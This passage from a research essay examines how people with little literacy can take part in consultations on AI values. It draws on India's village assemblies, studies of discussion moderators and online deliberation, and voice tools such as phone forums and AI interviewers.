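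Organisers can also recruit people without relying on reading or the internet. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes how organisers in The Gambia chose 30 people for an assembly in October 2025. They drew six villages in each of seven districts by raffle, in front of the district coordinators. In each village they knocked on every fourth door until they had five people, for a total of 210 candidates. Software then selected 30, balanced by gender, age, livelihood and district. It didn't balance for schooling, so the 30 could by chance have had more or less schooling than the candidates as a whole.

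### In-person assemblies on AI

Most planned community assemblies on AI have not yet taken place. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make such assemblies and a global citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly, the Digital Empowerment Foundation and Ugandan Women in AI. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, is its interim secretariat.

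The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises the campaign's white paper, which proposes linking local deliberation to global forums. The Living Library's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence* describes an earlier report by Connected by Data, which set out five possible designs for citizens' assemblies on AI. In one design, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports.

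Tim Davies (2026), in *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track*, distinguishes three formats:

| Format | Length | Number of people | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community conversation | 1.5 to 3 hours | No set number | Anyone who comes |
| Community assembly | 4 to 16 hours | 15 to 50 | People invited with diversity in mind |
| Citizens' assembly | 30 to 40 hours | 30 to 100 | A random sample balanced by demographics |

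In September 2026, the campaign had not yet written its guide to running community assemblies. The work was planned for October, according to CSPO's *Catalysing community dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an event notice from a science policy centre at Arizona State University.

People have discussed AI face to face in other projects, such as the workshop in Taipei on AI regulation. Within the Citizens' Track, Tim Davies ran a one-hour trial on 1 September 2026 for a Women's Institute (a local women's club) in the English village of Randwick. The 31 participants were women aged about 40 to 80.

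Much of the session needed no reading. Davies used printed pictures instead of slides, and asked people at each table to choose one that matched how they felt about AI and explain why. The pictures led members to tell stories about how people were already using AI and to raise subjects from medical research to mining. He also demonstrated an AI tool by speaking to it. But several members were visually impaired, and he admits he had not considered how they would take part in the picture activity. The handouts, printed on a small receipt printer, were in tiny type.

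The session also ended in writing. Time ran short, so people wrote their messages to government, industry or the community on cards instead of discussing them. Tim Davies collected 15 cards from 31 people. Lack of time probably explains the missing cards better than difficulty with writing, and half is still a much larger share than the minority of Polis participants who write a statement. But anyone who spoke well and handed in no card left the campaign no message to pass on. Collecting written cards after a spoken discussion requires participants to write, just as an online text box does. The Ugandan team avoided this by interviewing every participant at the end.

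Some participants found the session too favourable to AI. Davies tended to mention a fear first and then a hope, so that people wouldn't feel powerless, and asked them to imagine gradual improvements. A few participants felt this left little room for rejecting AI altogether. Organisers still influence how the question is framed when people meet in a village hall instead of online.

### People who cannot come

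In-person assemblies miss people who cannot travel, take time off or arrange care for their children or relatives. Gelauff and colleagues list family duties, mobility, health and scheduling among the constraints that an online format can ease. They built an online platform, so they have an interest in saying this, but they also acknowledge that online formats lose some benefits of meeting in person, such as the friendships and mutual understanding that develop over meals and coffee breaks.

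Longer assemblies give people more time to learn but restrict who can attend. A farmer in Bududa had to give up two days to attend. The Gambian assembly ran from 20 to 27 October, and few people with small children or animals to feed can leave home for that long. The citizens' assemblies in Tim Davies's scheme take four to six days. An organiser who runs a longer assembly may therefore get a better-informed group that is less like the population.

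The high attendance in Uganda and Tanzania suggests that most people will come if organisers invite them personally and pay their costs. Organisers can also pay for childcare or a carer for a relative, but money doesn't help people who are too ill to travel or women whose families object to their going.

Online text can reach many people who are stuck at home, but only if they can read. Both online text and a two-day in-person meeting miss a woman who cannot read and cannot leave her children for that long. The Ugandan interviewers could at least reach someone like her, because they held the first interview at her home and she would have had to leave only for the discussion.

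## Whom does spoken deliberation favour?

Spoken discussion still favours some people over others, even when it requires no reading or writing. Participants have to speak up in front of strangers or officials and make a case that someone will answer, and some have had far more practice at this than others. The largest body of evidence on how people with little schooling do this comes from India, where villagers argue in public meetings for roads, drinking water and welfare benefits.

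### India's village assemblies

India's constitution provides for open village assemblies called gram sabhas. Since a 1992 amendment, village councils have had to hold one at least twice a year. Residents can question officials about the budget, ask for public works and check the list of households poor enough to qualify for help. Sanyal and Rao (2018), in the *Introduction* to their book *Oral Democracy*, call the gram sabha the largest deliberative institution in history because it affects 800 million people. Their investigators recorded 298 of these meetings in four southern states in 2003 and 2004.

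The average meeting lasted 84 minutes and drew 83 people. Illiterate, landless and low-caste villagers were more likely to attend than their neighbours, the reverse of what happens on most online platforms. Sanyal and Rao attribute this to the benefits at stake. A household survey in a subset of the same villages found that holding a gram sabha raised the chance that a landless or illiterate person got a card for anti-poverty benefits by 25%. A consultation on chatbots offers no such benefit, so it might not attract the same people even if it were held in the same place.

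Many people who attended the village meetings said nothing. Women made up a third of the audience but spoke only 9% of the lines in the transcripts, and no woman spoke at about a third of the meetings. Dalits, members of castes once treated as "untouchable", made up 37% of the audience and spoke 11% of the lines, though the investigators could identify Dalit speakers in only some of the villages. The total also includes officials' speeches and replies, so village men did not speak all the remaining lines.

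### How villagers make a case

*Oral Democracy and Women's Oratory Competency in Indian Village Assemblies* (Sanyal, Rao and Prabhakar, 2015) prints long extracts from meetings in Tamil Nadu. Drinking water took up 28% of the discussion and roads 21%. At Mullupadi, 26 women and 40 men attended, and only two of the women spoke. Both were Dalits who led self-help groups, in which women save together and lend to one another. In a few sentences they listed eight problems, from missing buses to household rubbish in the water. The council's president replied that he had asked for 750,000 rupees to build roads, but the local member of the state assembly had told him to expect about 500,000, enough for one kilometre.

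At Marudur, the leader of a self-help group was the first member of the public to speak. She complained about the roads, the water supply, the lack of streetlights and a burial ground so wet that families had to lower bodies into standing water. Another woman offered to have her group pay 10% of the cost of repairs. Six women who mentioned no group then added details. One said there were snakes in the unlit streets, so children could not go out at night. Another said pregnant women could not travel on the roads. Some threatened a protest march. The president replied that the village already had a water pipe for every four or five houses, when the norm was one for ten to fifteen, and that some residents were cutting the pipes to take more.

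These women gave reasons, mostly by describing their experiences, and heard reasons in reply. But nobody asked whether the streetlights should wait so that the council could afford the water. Sanyal and Rao (2018, *Conclusion*) concede that outside Kerala they saw little thoughtful weighing of one need against another, and that many meetings fall short of even a minimal definition of deliberation. They use the term "oral democracy" instead, and value the meetings because citizens can hold officials accountable there. A developer who listened to such a meeting would learn a good deal about what people need and why, but much less about what they would give up to get it.

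### Two villages on either side of a border

To find out what makes some meetings better than others, Sanyal and Rao used India's 1956 redrawing of its southern states along language lines. India assigned each district mainly by its majority language, but people in the border areas spoke a mix of languages, so places that had shared rulers and land laws for two centuries ended up in different states. Bidar and Medak, for example, had both belonged to the princely state of Hyderabad, but Bidar went to Karnataka and Medak to Andhra Pradesh.

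Within four such pairs of districts, the researchers looked for subdistricts that still resembled each other in language. They measured the distance between two subdistricts by adding up this product for every language spoken there:

|a − b| × w

Here a and b are the shares of people in each subdistrict who have the language as their mother tongue, and w is the language's share in the two subdistricts combined. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. Suppose two subdistricts have equal populations. The first has 80% Kannada speakers and 20% Telugu speakers, and the second has 70% Kannada speakers and 30% Telugu speakers. The distance is 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.10. If the second had 20% Kannada speakers and 80% Telugu speakers, the distance would be 0.60. The team took the pairs with the smallest distances and picked villages in them at random.

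If villagers on one side of the border challenge officials and those on the other side plead with them, the likely cause is something the two states have done differently since 1956, rather than language or older history. The states' differences include schools, land reform and much else besides the rules for village meetings, so the comparison shows that state government matters but not which policy caused the difference.

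Sanyal and Rao studied the effect of literacy by comparing villages within the same state. This evidence is weaker, because a village where more people can read is probably also richer and better connected.

| State | What the state government did | What difference literacy made |
|---|---|---|
| Kerala | Gave village councils 40% of its development budget and trained residents to take part in planning | Villagers in more literate places argued more effectively |
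| Tamil Nadu | Held regular meetings at which officials shared information | The same |
| Karnataka | Pioneered the modern gram sabha in 1985 | In Bidar's least literate villages, meetings could be chaotic, with a few prominent people steering them |
| Andhra Pradesh | Neglected the councils and ran services through separate user groups | Almost none between villages with low and medium literacy |

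Sanyal and Rao conclude that some form of deliberation is possible where few people can read. They argue that illiteracy tends to make discussion haphazard rather than prevent it, and compare it to a blindfold, because people who may speak well cannot see the budget or the rules they are arguing about. As literacy rises, more people know how much money the council has and which benefits exist, so decisions in villages with medium or high literacy depend less on a few opinion leaders.

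They describe literacy's effect as nonlinear, meaning that discussion does not improve by the same amount with each rise in literacy. Much of the pattern in the table arises because literacy matters only where the state is responsive. In Andhra Pradesh, better-informed villagers had nobody responsive to talk to, and they petitioned passively whether or not their neighbours could read. A committed state can also make up for low literacy. According to the World Bank's *Oral democracy*, a short summary of the book, citizens press officials much harder in states that share information and require department staff to attend. If officials read the accounts aloud, people who cannot read them can still use them in their arguments.

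A simple count of speeches can be misleading. Kerala has the strongest record of participation of the four states, but much of the discussion there happens in neighbourhood groups and committees. Sanyal and colleagues found so little open debate in the main assemblies of Kerala and Andhra Pradesh that they could not rate the quality of women's contributions in either. Anyone who had analysed only those transcripts might have put the two states in the same category, although Kerala was the most committed of the four and Andhra Pradesh the least.

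The literacy figures are for whole villages, not individual speakers. A village may have good discussions because its literate residents do the talking, while those who cannot read stay as silent as they would elsewhere. Sanyal and Rao also judged quality by repeatedly reading English translations of uneven accuracy. They had already sorted these by state and literacy, so their expectations could have influenced what they noticed. The tapes are also more than twenty years old. A later study that followed villages in and around Bidar for ten years found that people had become much better informed, though this had changed how meetings ran more than what they achieved.

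### Can people learn to speak in public?

Oral competence is skill in making a case aloud in public. Sanyal and colleagues count speakers as competent only if they get a response, start a discussion or bring about a decision. They compare this skill to rhetoric in ancient Athens, where citizens hired travelling tutors to teach them to persuade an assembly. In colonial India, people had to petition the government in writing, which shut out anyone who could not write or pay a scribe. The gram sabha lets people make their requests aloud, but this favours those who speak well.

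Members of self-help groups meet every week or two to decide who should get a loan, and a member who wants one has to persuade the others. To see whether this practice carried over to the village assembly, Sanyal and colleagues coded what women said in 255 transcripts. They rated a contribution as high quality if the speaker gave some context, treated the problem as a public one, knew which officials were responsible, and got a serious response from the officials and men present.

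| | Self-help group members | All women |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality contributions, Karnataka | 82% | 51% |
| High-quality contributions, Tamil Nadu | 60% | 52% |
| Share of issues raised that concerned housing, Tamil Nadu | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| Share of issues raised that concerned food, Tamil Nadu | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Group members also combined styles. A typical member described a problem, said whom it harmed and then told the council to fix it. Other women usually did only one of these, often in a one-sentence complaint.

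The figures probably overstate how much women learn from group membership. Confident women may be more likely to join a group, or to be sent by it to the assembly. The researchers also usually recognised members by how they introduced themselves. A woman who begins by saying that she speaks for a group has already given some context and presented her problem as shared, which gives her an advantage in the rating. Roughly half of all women's contributions were high quality, although most of these women were not known to belong to a group. In Tamil Nadu, only 12 of the 63 women whom the researchers identified as informal leaders were group members. Others had jobs, such as running a government day-care centre, that may have given them the same kind of practice.

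The last two rows of the table show that group members hardly ever mentioned food or housing, which other women raised several times as often. The members may have started speaking for the group, or learned that officials respond better to public problems than to private ones. Either way, anyone collecting values who relied on the most practised women to speak for the rest would have heard much less about food and housing.

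### Speaking and being heard

In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used software to analyse a separate set of meeting transcripts from Tamil Nadu. Women were less likely than men to speak, had less influence on the topics discussed and were less likely to get a relevant reply from officials. Even so, citizens used the assemblies to challenge elected officials and tell them what the village lacked.

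Their results also suggest that putting women in leadership posts could help. India reserves some village presidencies for women, and where a woman held the post, other women were more likely to be heard.

The Pudhu Vaazhvu Project, a state programme in Tamil Nadu, builds women's networks and teaches members how to deal with village government. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy compared assemblies in villages with the project to those in similar villages without it. Women in the project villages were more likely to attend and to speak, and they spoke for longer. But the researchers found no evidence that these women had more influence over the topics discussed, or that officials gave them more relevant answers. Some of the additional talk was about the project itself, which may have displaced other topics the women would have raised.

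This fits Lynn Sanders's argument that some listeners discount certain people however good their reasons are. Unlike the project, which changed the speakers, the quota changed who chaired the meeting. An organiser who only coaches shy participants may therefore find that women speak more but the conclusions stay much the same.

### The person who leads the discussion

Officials run the gram sabha, but most consultations have a discussion leader with no formal power over the participants. Such a leader can still have a lot of influence. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, studied a national series of meetings in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state off central Africa. The organisers had assigned leaders to meetings at random, so large differences between leaders' meetings are hard to attribute to local conditions, such as a lack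 of schools that made participants favour spending on them. On many questions, who led the meeting explained more than a third of the variation in the results.

The discussion leaders in Kampala also strongly influenced meetings about city services. To prevent this, the organisers of James Fishkin's deliberative polls train moderators to give everyone a chance to speak and to keep their own opinions to themselves. In the Tanzanian experiment on natural gas, which Fishkin helped to run, Sandefur and colleagues found no evidence that facilitators had influenced people's opinions.

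Moderators' restraint is a plausible reason for the contrast, but no one has tested it by training some moderators to hold back and letting others do as they liked. The Tanzanian team also interviewed participants individually by phone afterwards, without the facilitator present, which alone might have reduced the facilitator's influence on the results. Organisers who use several moderators can at least assign them at random, as in São Tomé. This costs almost nothing and lets them check afterwards whether the conclusions depended on who was leading.

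### Young Americans on a video platform

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform automates part of the moderator's job. It queues speakers, limits turns to 45 seconds and prompts quiet participants to speak. Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analysed 9,810 speeches from a May 2021 deliberative poll held on an automated video platform of this kind. Over two days, 664 young Americans discussed electoral reform, a climate jobs programme and economic inequality. They met in groups of about ten, with 60 groups on the first day and 56 on the second.

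Kim counted being male, white or more educated as a social advantage, and measured how each person performed in the discussion in four ways:

- Speaking time, in seconds.
- The number of turns.
- The number of speeches that gave an argument for or against a proposal. A language model picked these out, and in an earlier test it had been almost as accurate as human coders.
- How formal the language was. Software scored this from small words, because analytical prose uses more articles and prepositions, while personal talk uses more pronouns and negations.

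The table shows the differences on the first and second day for the first three measures, among people who spoke.

| Comparison | Speaking time | Turns | Speeches with an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men against women | +34%, +54% | +27%, +33% | +19%, +33% |
| White against non-white participants | +22%, +27% | +22%, +24% | +24%, +22% |
| Graduates and postgraduates against students on a bachelor's degree | +30%, +54% | +28%, +42% | +20%, +37% |
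| Less educated participants against students on a bachelor's degree | +5%, +26% | no clear difference, +27% | no clear difference, +20% |

The gaps add up for people with more than one advantage. In Kim's model, a non-white woman studying for a bachelor's degree who spoke on the first day would talk for about 150 seconds, and a white man studying for the same kind of degree for about 245. On the second day the figures were 145 and 283 seconds.

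Men gave more arguments mainly because they talked more. Their lead in arguments was smaller than their lead in speaking time, so they gave roughly 11% to 14% fewer arguments per minute than women. The first three measures are so closely correlated (0.94 or higher) that they amount to one measure of how much a person talks. Formal language is only weakly related to them. Men scored somewhat higher on it, and less educated participants scored lower on the first day. Iris Marion Young would have objected to treating formal language as an advantage in reasoning, since someone who tells a story about her mother will use many pronouns and score low, however good her point is.

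Speaking time varied much more between individuals than between these groups. Gender, race and education together explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. Kim's margins of error are also much too small, because the statistical model treats every second of speech almost as if it were a separate event, when a person who has talked for ten seconds usually carries on. The gap between men and women would probably still exceed a correctly calculated margin of error, but the 5% difference in the last row would not.

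Less educated participants were the most likely to say nothing. On the first day, their odds of staying silent were nearly four times those of bachelor's students. By the second day, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and the less educated participants who spoke talked for longer than the students did. They may have gained confidence, or had more to say about inequality than about voting systems. Some of the quieter ones may also have left, since the number of less educated participants fell by about 12% on the second day, compared with 6% or 7% for the more educated.

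### Did talking more win people over?

Kim used the test from Uganda's deliberative polls, which checks how often a group's average opinion moves towards the starting view of its advantaged members. Across 460 combinations of group and issue, this happened between 48% and 58% of the time, depending on which of eleven definitions of advantage was used. If advantage made no difference, one would expect a figure near half. The figure was highest for the best-educated white men, so opinion may have moved slightly towards their views. As in Uganda, though, the test does not measure the size of each shift.

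In a second test, Kim measured how far each participant's first opinion was from that of the most expressive quarter of the group, and checked whether a bigger gap led to a bigger change of mind. The gap had a clear effect on only two of eight issues. People moved towards the expressive members on ranked-choice voting and away from them on whether a climate programme should put vulnerable communities first. Less educated participants seemed to follow the expressive members more than others did on a regional minimum income and a wealth tax, but they went the other way on funding for the climate programme.

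So the people who talked most did not consistently sway what others thought. Participants had also read briefing materials and heard experts, and they gave their final opinions privately in a survey, all of which would weaken a fluent speaker's influence.

Most of these participants were students, and fewer than 30 of the 623 who gave their details had left high school without a diploma or were still attending it. The "less educated" participants were usually on a two-year course or had some college education. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a farmer from Bidar would fare in the same video room.

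### What a queue can and cannot do

Nobody can tell from Kim's results whether automated turn-taking helped, because every group used the same software. The gaps might have been wider without it, or narrower with a good human moderator. The Community Forum's online voice discussions, which had minimal facilitation by students, also had a racial gap, but the two events differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

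An automated moderator can apply the same rules to every group, which is a clear advantage over the leaders in São Tomé. But if those rules favour some people, they do so in every group, so comparing groups won't reveal the bias. To detect it, the organisers would have to vary the rules deliberately, for example by giving a random half of the groups shorter turns or no button for interrupting.

The queue deals with people who talk over others, but it does less for people who never ask to speak, because participants on this platform must press a button to join in. On the first day, 61 of 589 participants never spoke. A moderator, whether human or automated, could open each topic by inviting everyone in turn, with the right to pass. This would remove the need to volunteer, though some people would find it more frightening than staying silent. In Marudur it helped that others went first, as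 the six women who belonged to no known group began to speak only after members of the self-help groups had complained about the same roads and water.

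## Can voice tools reach people who do not write?

People at a village assembly or in a video discussion have to speak at a set time, in front of others. Tools that record people one at a time let them contribute without an audience or typing. Most of these tools also leave out discussion, which makes them more like Polis than a gram sabha.

### Four designs

A phone menu works on any handset and needs no internet connection. The caller dials a number, listens to recorded options and presses a key to choose one. On CGNet Swara, a citizens' news service in rural central India, callers press 1 to record a message of up to three minutes, or 2 to hear the latest messages from others. Moderators check each message before releasing it.

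Sending a voice note in a messaging app such as WhatsApp requires a smartphone and a data connection. The participant presses a button, speaks and sends the recording, and the organiser can answer in the same way. Many people already send voice notes to friends, so they have little to learn.

Some web surveys also let respondents answer by voice. The respondent reads a question on the screen and records an answer, which software turns into text. Unless the survey also plays the question aloud, this helps people who find typing hard but not people who cannot read.

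An AI interviewer asks questions aloud and responds to the answers. Dalmia, Midha and Doshi (2026), in *FormBharo*, describe one that they are piloting with ARMMAN, an Indian health charity, to enrol low-income mothers in a care programme by phone. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Software detects that the caller has stopped speaking and turns her words into text.
2. A language model picks out the answers, such as her name or how many months pregnant she is.
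3. Fixed rules check each answer (a phone number must have ten digits, for example) and choose the next question.
4. A second language model words that question, and a synthetic voice speaks it.

If an answer fails the check, the agent asks again. After a few failures it either skips the question or ends the call. In the version Dalmia and colleagues tested, the agent hangs up if it cannot make out the caller's district, so mishearing can exclude people as well as distort their answers. The share of the form that the system filled in correctly was up to 41 percentage points lower with recorded Hindi speech than with perfect transcripts.

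### Who called CGNet Swara

CGNet began as a website and mailing list about the state of Chhattisgarh, where 0.5% of people had internet access. It added the phone menu in 2010 to reach everyone else. *Revisiting CGNet Swara and its Impact in Rural India* (Marathe, O'Neill and colleagues, 2015) reports that the service had received 575,000 calls and published 6,900 messages by March 2015. Callers also recorded 287 reports that officials had fixed a problem, such as unpaid wages or a broken water pump, after a message about it. In July 2014, a bricklayer reported a cholera outbreak that had killed three people in his village in ten days. A medical team arrived the day after his message appeared.

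For the first six months, callers paid for a long-distance call. The organisers then switched to "missed calls", which are common in India. The caller dials and hangs up while the phone is still ringing, and the server calls back. This made the call free for the caller and cost the organisation about 1.2 US cents a minute.

It is less clear that the service reached people who cannot write. Mudliar, Donner and Thies (2013), in *Emergent Practices Around CGNet Swara*, interviewed 31 callers. The 22 who gave personal details could all read and had at least eight years of schooling. The sample was small and not random, and the other nine may have had less education. But activists and charity workers seem to have used the service most, often on other people's behalf. In two months of messages that the researchers studied closely, about a fifth of contributors raised someone else's grievance. An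 activist might therefore take a complaint to officials for a labourer who could not read, but would put it in the activist's own words.

By 2015, CGNet Swara's founder, an editor and eight moderators, some with only primary schooling, were checking its messages. They discarded inaudible ones and required contributors to give their name and location. If a message was suitable but lacked details, a moderator phoned the contributor to explain what was missing, then called daily for up to five days to remind them to record it again. These calls prompt people who express themselves badly to try again, which Polis does not do, but they take a lot of staff time, and the service was publishing only about seven messages a day.

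In *Sangeet Swara*, Vashistha, Cutrell and colleagues tried a cheaper method on a phone forum for songs, poems and jokes, where callers sorted and voted on one another's recordings by pressing keys. In eleven weeks, 1,521 people cast 140,000 votes, and they put recordings in the right category 98% of the time. Callers may find it harder to judge whether a statement about AI is clear and relevant than to recognise a song. Still, the forum shows that voting, the main task on Polis, can work on a basic phone.

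### Speaking or typing the same answer

Two sets of experiments randomly assigned people to speak or type their answers to open questions. In *Innovating the collection of open-ended answers*, Gavras, Höhne and colleagues (2022) asked Germans on smartphones about the country's most important problem, the chancellor and four political parties. In *We Need to Talk*, Galasso, Nannicini and Nozza (2024) ran three surveys in Italy, the first about artificial intelligence.

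| | Germany, typed | Germany, spoken | Italy, typed | Italy, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the survey | 87% | 55% | 98% | 65% |
| Average words per answer | 22 to 28 | 31 to 39 | About 11 | About 25 |

Spoken answers were longer, but far fewer people gave them. In Germany, those who finished the spoken version skipped 25% to 28% of the open questions, compared with less than 5% in the typed version. About 85% of those who started the typed version answered any given question, compared with only about 40% of those who started the spoken version. These figures probably understate people's reluctance to record themselves, because the German survey admitted only those who had said they were willing to give both kinds of answer.

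The people who refused were not very distinctive. In Italy, women, retired people, those less confident with technology and those using a computer instead of a phone were slightly more likely to drop out if they had to speak, but the statistical evidence is weak. In Germany, Green voters made up 32% of those who finished the typed version and 26% of those who finished the spoken one. The share with little education was about the same in both (22% and 24%), so asking for speech had little effect on whether these people finished.

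Another German experiment, *Examining final comment questions with requests for written and oral answers*, found no difference between the written and oral formats in how often people left the question blank. The question asked only for a closing comment on the survey, which many people may skip in any format.

Galasso and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as people get used to recording answers. An organiser could also avoid much of the loss by offering both formats. One group in the second Italian survey had that choice, but the researchers left that group out of their analysis.

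### More topics each, fewer overall

In Germany, people who spoke mentioned more topics each on five of the six questions. On the country's most important problem, for example, they averaged 2.07 topics, compared with 1.70 for those who typed. But as a group, the people who typed covered a wider range. Gavras and colleagues measured this with the effective number of topics:

1 / (t₁² + t₂² + … + tₙ²)

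The effective number of topics is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of t, where each t is one topic's share of everything people said. If four topics have 25% each, the effective number is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is 1 / (0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 1.9, because most of what people said is about one topic. On the question about the most important problem, the effective number was 23.6 for typed answers and 19.5 for spoken ones. Typed answers also scored higher on four of the other five questions, but the researchers could not test whether the differences were due to chance.

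Gavras and colleagues suggest that typing gives people time to search their memory, while speakers say what comes to mind first. Organisers may therefore do better with speech if they want to know how people reason, and with text if they want a long list of different ideas.

The Italian results bear on the complaint that written platforms favour general rules over particular cases. When asked when people should be able to retire, participants who typed were more likely to propose a single rule for everyone, while those who spoke were more likely to say it should depend on a worker's job or circumstances. Spoken answers also referred more often to personal experience, and ChatGPT, which the researchers used as a judge, rated them as more informative. Participants did not have to fit their ideas on a card, so typing alone seems to make answers more general.

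Dropout may explain part of the difference, however. A third of the Italians who had to speak left before the end, and those who stayed may have been more talkative to begin with. Neither set of experiments can show what people who do not write would say, because all the participants had signed up for online surveys and nearly all of those asked to type managed to do so.

### When a machine calls

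Organisers can also phone people instead of waiting for them to call. *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* (Avdeenko, Gaertner and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of this approach with 12,017 people in rural Pakistan who had received help from two charities. The researchers randomly assigned people to calls from a human interviewer, automated calls or a mixture of the two. The automated calls played recorded questions, which people answered on the keypad.

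| Step | Human interviewer | Automated call |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up | Nearly 80% | About a third |
| Agreed to take part, of those who picked up | 96.5% | About 7.5% |
| Finished, of those who agreed | About 96% | About 9% |
| Finished, of everyone called | About 74% | About 0.2% |

Everyone in the study had agreed to take part when a human interviewer first phoned them, so the automated calls did not come from complete strangers. People later said they dropped these calls because they were busy, mistrusted automated calls or feared losing phone credit. So few people finished that a completed automated interview cost 88 times as much as one with a human interviewer. CGNet Swara's callers, by contrast, chose to get in touch and had often heard about the service from someone they knew.

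AI interviewers can come closer to holding a conversation, which may keep more people on the line. The most direct evidence is from Maurya's (2026) *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI*, which studied 315 married women in four rural districts of northern India in late 2025. Of these women, 38% had never been to school and another 44% had only primary education. Each woman answered the same ten questions in one of six formats.

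| Format | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Paper form, read aloud by a local volunteer | 46% |
| Web form with optional audio | 51% |
| Plain automated voice, on a web page | 68% |
| Plain automated voice, by phone | 74% |
| AI interviewer that reassured women and reminded them they could skip questions | 83% |
| The same, with local forms of address and murmurs such as "hmm" | 89% |

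These figures are weaker evidence for voice than they appear, because the paper format was also spoken. A volunteer read out every question and wrote down the answer, so the women did not have to read, yet they answered fewer questions than in any other format. The last four questions were about menstruation, contraception and who decides whether to have another child. Embarrassment in front of a local volunteer explains the low figure better than illiteracy does. If so, the study shows that some women will tell a machine things they won't tell a neighbour, and this may not carry over to questions about AI, which are less intimate.

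Maurya did not assign the formats at random. Each of 21 volunteers used only one format with 15 women, so a tactful volunteer could have raised a format's score. Maurya found no significant differences between volunteers using the same format, but with three or four volunteers per format, the test could easily have missed them. Maurya also did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a woman who wants to please a polite caller may answer every question without saying what she thinks.

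Neither the women nor the community health workers who helped design the calls knew that the interviewer was an AI. Maurya worried that explaining this properly might take extra training, and acknowledges that hiding it limits informed consent. An AI developer could hardly hide the AI in a consultation about AI. People who know they are talking to a machine may also hang up more often, as they did in Pakistan.

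Better tests are under way. Koca, whose team builds AI voice agents, describes a trial in Kenya that randomly assigns 800 people to a human or AI caller and asks about their confidence in vaccines. In *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) registered a trial that randomly gives job applicants a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. But applicants have a stronger reason to stay on the line than people who are phoned about rules for a chatbot. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes a 123-question AI phone interview of 104 members of an American survey panel, but they are more used to being interviewed than most villagers.

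AI interviewers can be more consistent than human ones. Hirmer, Leonard and colleagues (2021), in *Building Representative Corpora from Illiterate Communities*, point out that everyone who answers online sees the same text, whereas people who cannot read need an interviewer, and a large study needs several. Each interviewer's manner and beliefs can affect the answers. Using a single synthetic voice avoids this variation, but any bias it has is repeated in every interview, as with an automated moderator.

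### How long it takes to listen

Most of these tools collect people's views without letting them respond to one another. Mudliar and colleagues found that the phone menu brought more people into CGNet but made two-way conversation harder than on the website.

Voice forums can let people reply to one another. On Baang, a phone forum in Pakistan, callers left about 124,000 spoken comments on 44,000 recordings in eight months, or nearly three per recording. This allows more exchange than Polis does, but people can weigh one another's reasons only if they have time to listen to them.

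Vashistha, Garg and colleagues (2019) studied Baang and Sangeet Swara in *Threats, Abuses, Flirting, and Blackmail*. They had assistants listen to 10,361 recordings, which lasted about 140 hours in total, or an average of 49 seconds each. On Polis, the median first visit lasts four minutes and includes 28 votes, or about nine seconds per statement. The table applies both speeds to the numbers from Anthropic's public consultation.

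| Task for one person | Written statements, 9 seconds each | Recordings, 49 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on 28 | 4 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Go through the 275 that moderators kept | 41 minutes | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Check all 1,127 that participants submitted | 2 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours 20 minutes |

Recordings take longer mainly because people say more in them. At 150 words a minute, 49 seconds of speech is about 120 words. A full Polis card holds about 23 words, which would take about nine seconds to read aloud, so a phone menu that read out short statements and had callers press a key would be nearly as fast as the website. But someone would still have to turn each caller's story into a one-sentence rule.

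Longer options are harder to compare by ear. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, notes a concern that people favour the first or last choice they hear, especially when there are many. OpenAI's task of ranking four full chatbot answers would be very hard by ear, because the listener would have to remember the first answer while hearing the fourth.

Readers can also skim a page and go back to an earlier line, while listeners mostly have to hear recordings in order. CGNet Swara plays callers only the four latest messages to keep its phone lines free. At seven new messages a day, each one can be heard by phone for about 14 hours. The website keeps years of written summaries that anyone can search, but people who cannot read are limited to the few messages on the phone line. Officials and journalists also mostly read the summaries instead of listening.

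People Powered's *Using AI during a participatory process, part 2* describes Cortico, a tool that transcribes recorded conversations and finds patterns in them. It keeps the original audio, so staff can go straight to the relevant passage. This saves time for the people who analyse a consultation, but it helps less with letting participants hear one another.

### Whom voice excludes or exposes

A tool that accepts only speech excludes many deaf people, and people whose speech is hard for listeners to understand or for software to recognise. They need a written or signed alternative, so replacing text with voice excludes a different group of people. Blind people, however, took up Sangeet Swara in unexpected numbers, and most of the men on Baang were blind.

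Women could use these forums but rarely did. Two studies found that they recorded about 12% of the messages on CGNet Swara, 5% on Sangeet Swara and 6% on Baang. In India's village assemblies, women speak a similar share of the lines, 9%, so moving the discussion to the phone did not solve the problem of low participation. Vashistha and colleagues found that women on Sangeet Swara and Baang faced abuse, threats and unwanted flirting, and that the men responsible often ganged up on anyone who objected. Baang's button for reporting abuse evidently did not stop it.

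A voice usually reveals the speaker's gender, and often their age and region, none of which a Polis card shows directly. This can affect the results as well as the speaker. Earlier research on Sangeet Swara found that women's recordings drew extra votes from men who were flirting. To protect themselves, some women used false names or recorded their children's voices.

Shared phones cause another problem. Of the 1,016 phone numbers in the study, 159 had recordings from both men and women. An organiser who allows one vote per number would therefore give some couples or families a single vote. When a server returns a missed call, someone else in the house may answer, and in some families men decide when women may use the phone.

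People who complain about officials or employers also risk being recognised. A journalist in Chhattisgarh told Mudliar and colleagues that everybody knows everybody in the villages, so a caller could easily be traced and punished. None of the callers they interviewed reported such pressure, however. A consultation on AI values does not need the names and locations that CGNet Swara needs to get problems fixed.

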